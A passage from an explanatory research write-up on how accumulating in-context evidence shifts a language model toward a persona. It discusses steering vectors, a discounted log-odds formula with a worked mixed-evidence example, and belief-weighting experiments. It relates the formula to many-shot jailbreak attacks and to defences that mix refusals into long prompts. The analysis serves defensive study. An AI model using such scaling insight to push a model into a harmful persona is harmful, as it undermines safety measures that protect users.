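Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Microsoft's phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that their method of building vectors may be at fault, or that these models may represent the persona non-linearly or not distinctly enough for any vector to capture it. Where steering worked, it usually worked only at one layer or a few, such as layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B.

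The formula also allows for only two possibilities, that a persona is present or that it is absent. The swapped-label task fits this assumption because it has only two candidate tasks, even though it has three possible answers. But if a model has an ordinary, a brusque and an abusive persona, the probability of the behaviour could rise in steps, as in the earlier example, and a single log odds can't describe that.

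### Mixed evidence

In all these experiments, every example in the prompt pointed towards the target persona. Real conversations contain evidence in both directions. The derivation in the appendix of Bigelow and colleagues does allow for mixed examples, although they didn't test any. If n₊ examples match the persona, n₋ contradict it and n is the total, the evidence is:

γ·n^(−d)·(n₊ − n₋)

Discounting means, oddly, that adding equal numbers of matching and contradicting examples can lower the persona's probability. With γ = 1, d = 0.5 and b = −4.6 again, a prompt with 36 matching examples gives evidence of 36/6 = 6 and a probability of 80%. Adding 32 more matching examples and 32 contradicting ones keeps the difference at 36 but raises the total to 100, so the evidence falls to 36/10 = 3.6 and the probability to 27%. An ordinary Bayesian learner would stay at 80%, because equal amounts of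 opposite evidence cancel.

Either prediction could be wrong for a real model, and the experiment would be easy to run. The result matters for defences that mix refusals or harmless exchanges into a long prompt. If the discount depends on the total number of examples, even a balanced mixture weakens an attack. Otherwise, the added examples help only when they outnumber the new harmful ones.

The formula also ignores the order of the evidence, but coin experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that order matters. They measured how many new flips a model's existing belief was worth. A record of 64 flips should be worth 64 new ones, but across nine open models it was worth between 20 and 53, so the older flips counted for less than the new ones. A one-line summary of the same 64 flips was worth between 9 and 151. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest,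 with 8 billion.

The gap nearly disappeared when a reasoning step first wrote the counts of heads and tails into the context. The 64 flips then carried as much weight as 58 to 67 new ones, whether the model was given the record or the summary. Coin flips are very different from personas, but an assistant that replaces the early part of a conversation with a summary would face the same issue. A crossing point measured on full transcripts might not apply to it, because n counts examples regardless of the form in which the model reads them.

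### From lists of examples to ordinary text

Free text has no natural unit like the shot. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories one sentence at a time and asked it after each sentence to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was. The ratings rose and fell with the plot, so a curve that only rises with n could not describe them. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped there.

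The researchers still consider the Bayesian interpretation sound, but say the growth of evidence is harder to model directly because it varies enormously with the text. For example, a single sentence can reverse an impression built up over a page. They studied the structure of the beliefs instead, and could predict the model's ratings fairly accurately from its activations while it read the story, before anyone asked about emotions.

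Their steering results also make it harder to treat each belief as having its own separate prior. Steering towards sadness raised anger ratings and lowered happiness ratings, and the side effects were generally larger between related emotions. If personas are related in the same way, steering against one could change the priors of several others, and a developer would have to check those too.

Conversations fall between a list of examples and a story. Samanta and colleagues include a design that could make the persona tests more like conversations. A model hears about a social dispute one detail at a time. Its replies are either fixed as "Noted." or part of a simulated conversation in which another model plays the user. After each turn, the experimenters ask whether the person was in the wrong, then leave that question out of the conversation so it can't influence later turns. Asking persona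 questions in the same way would show whether a conversation has a crossing point, and whether it comes at a similar place in different conversations that present the same evidence.
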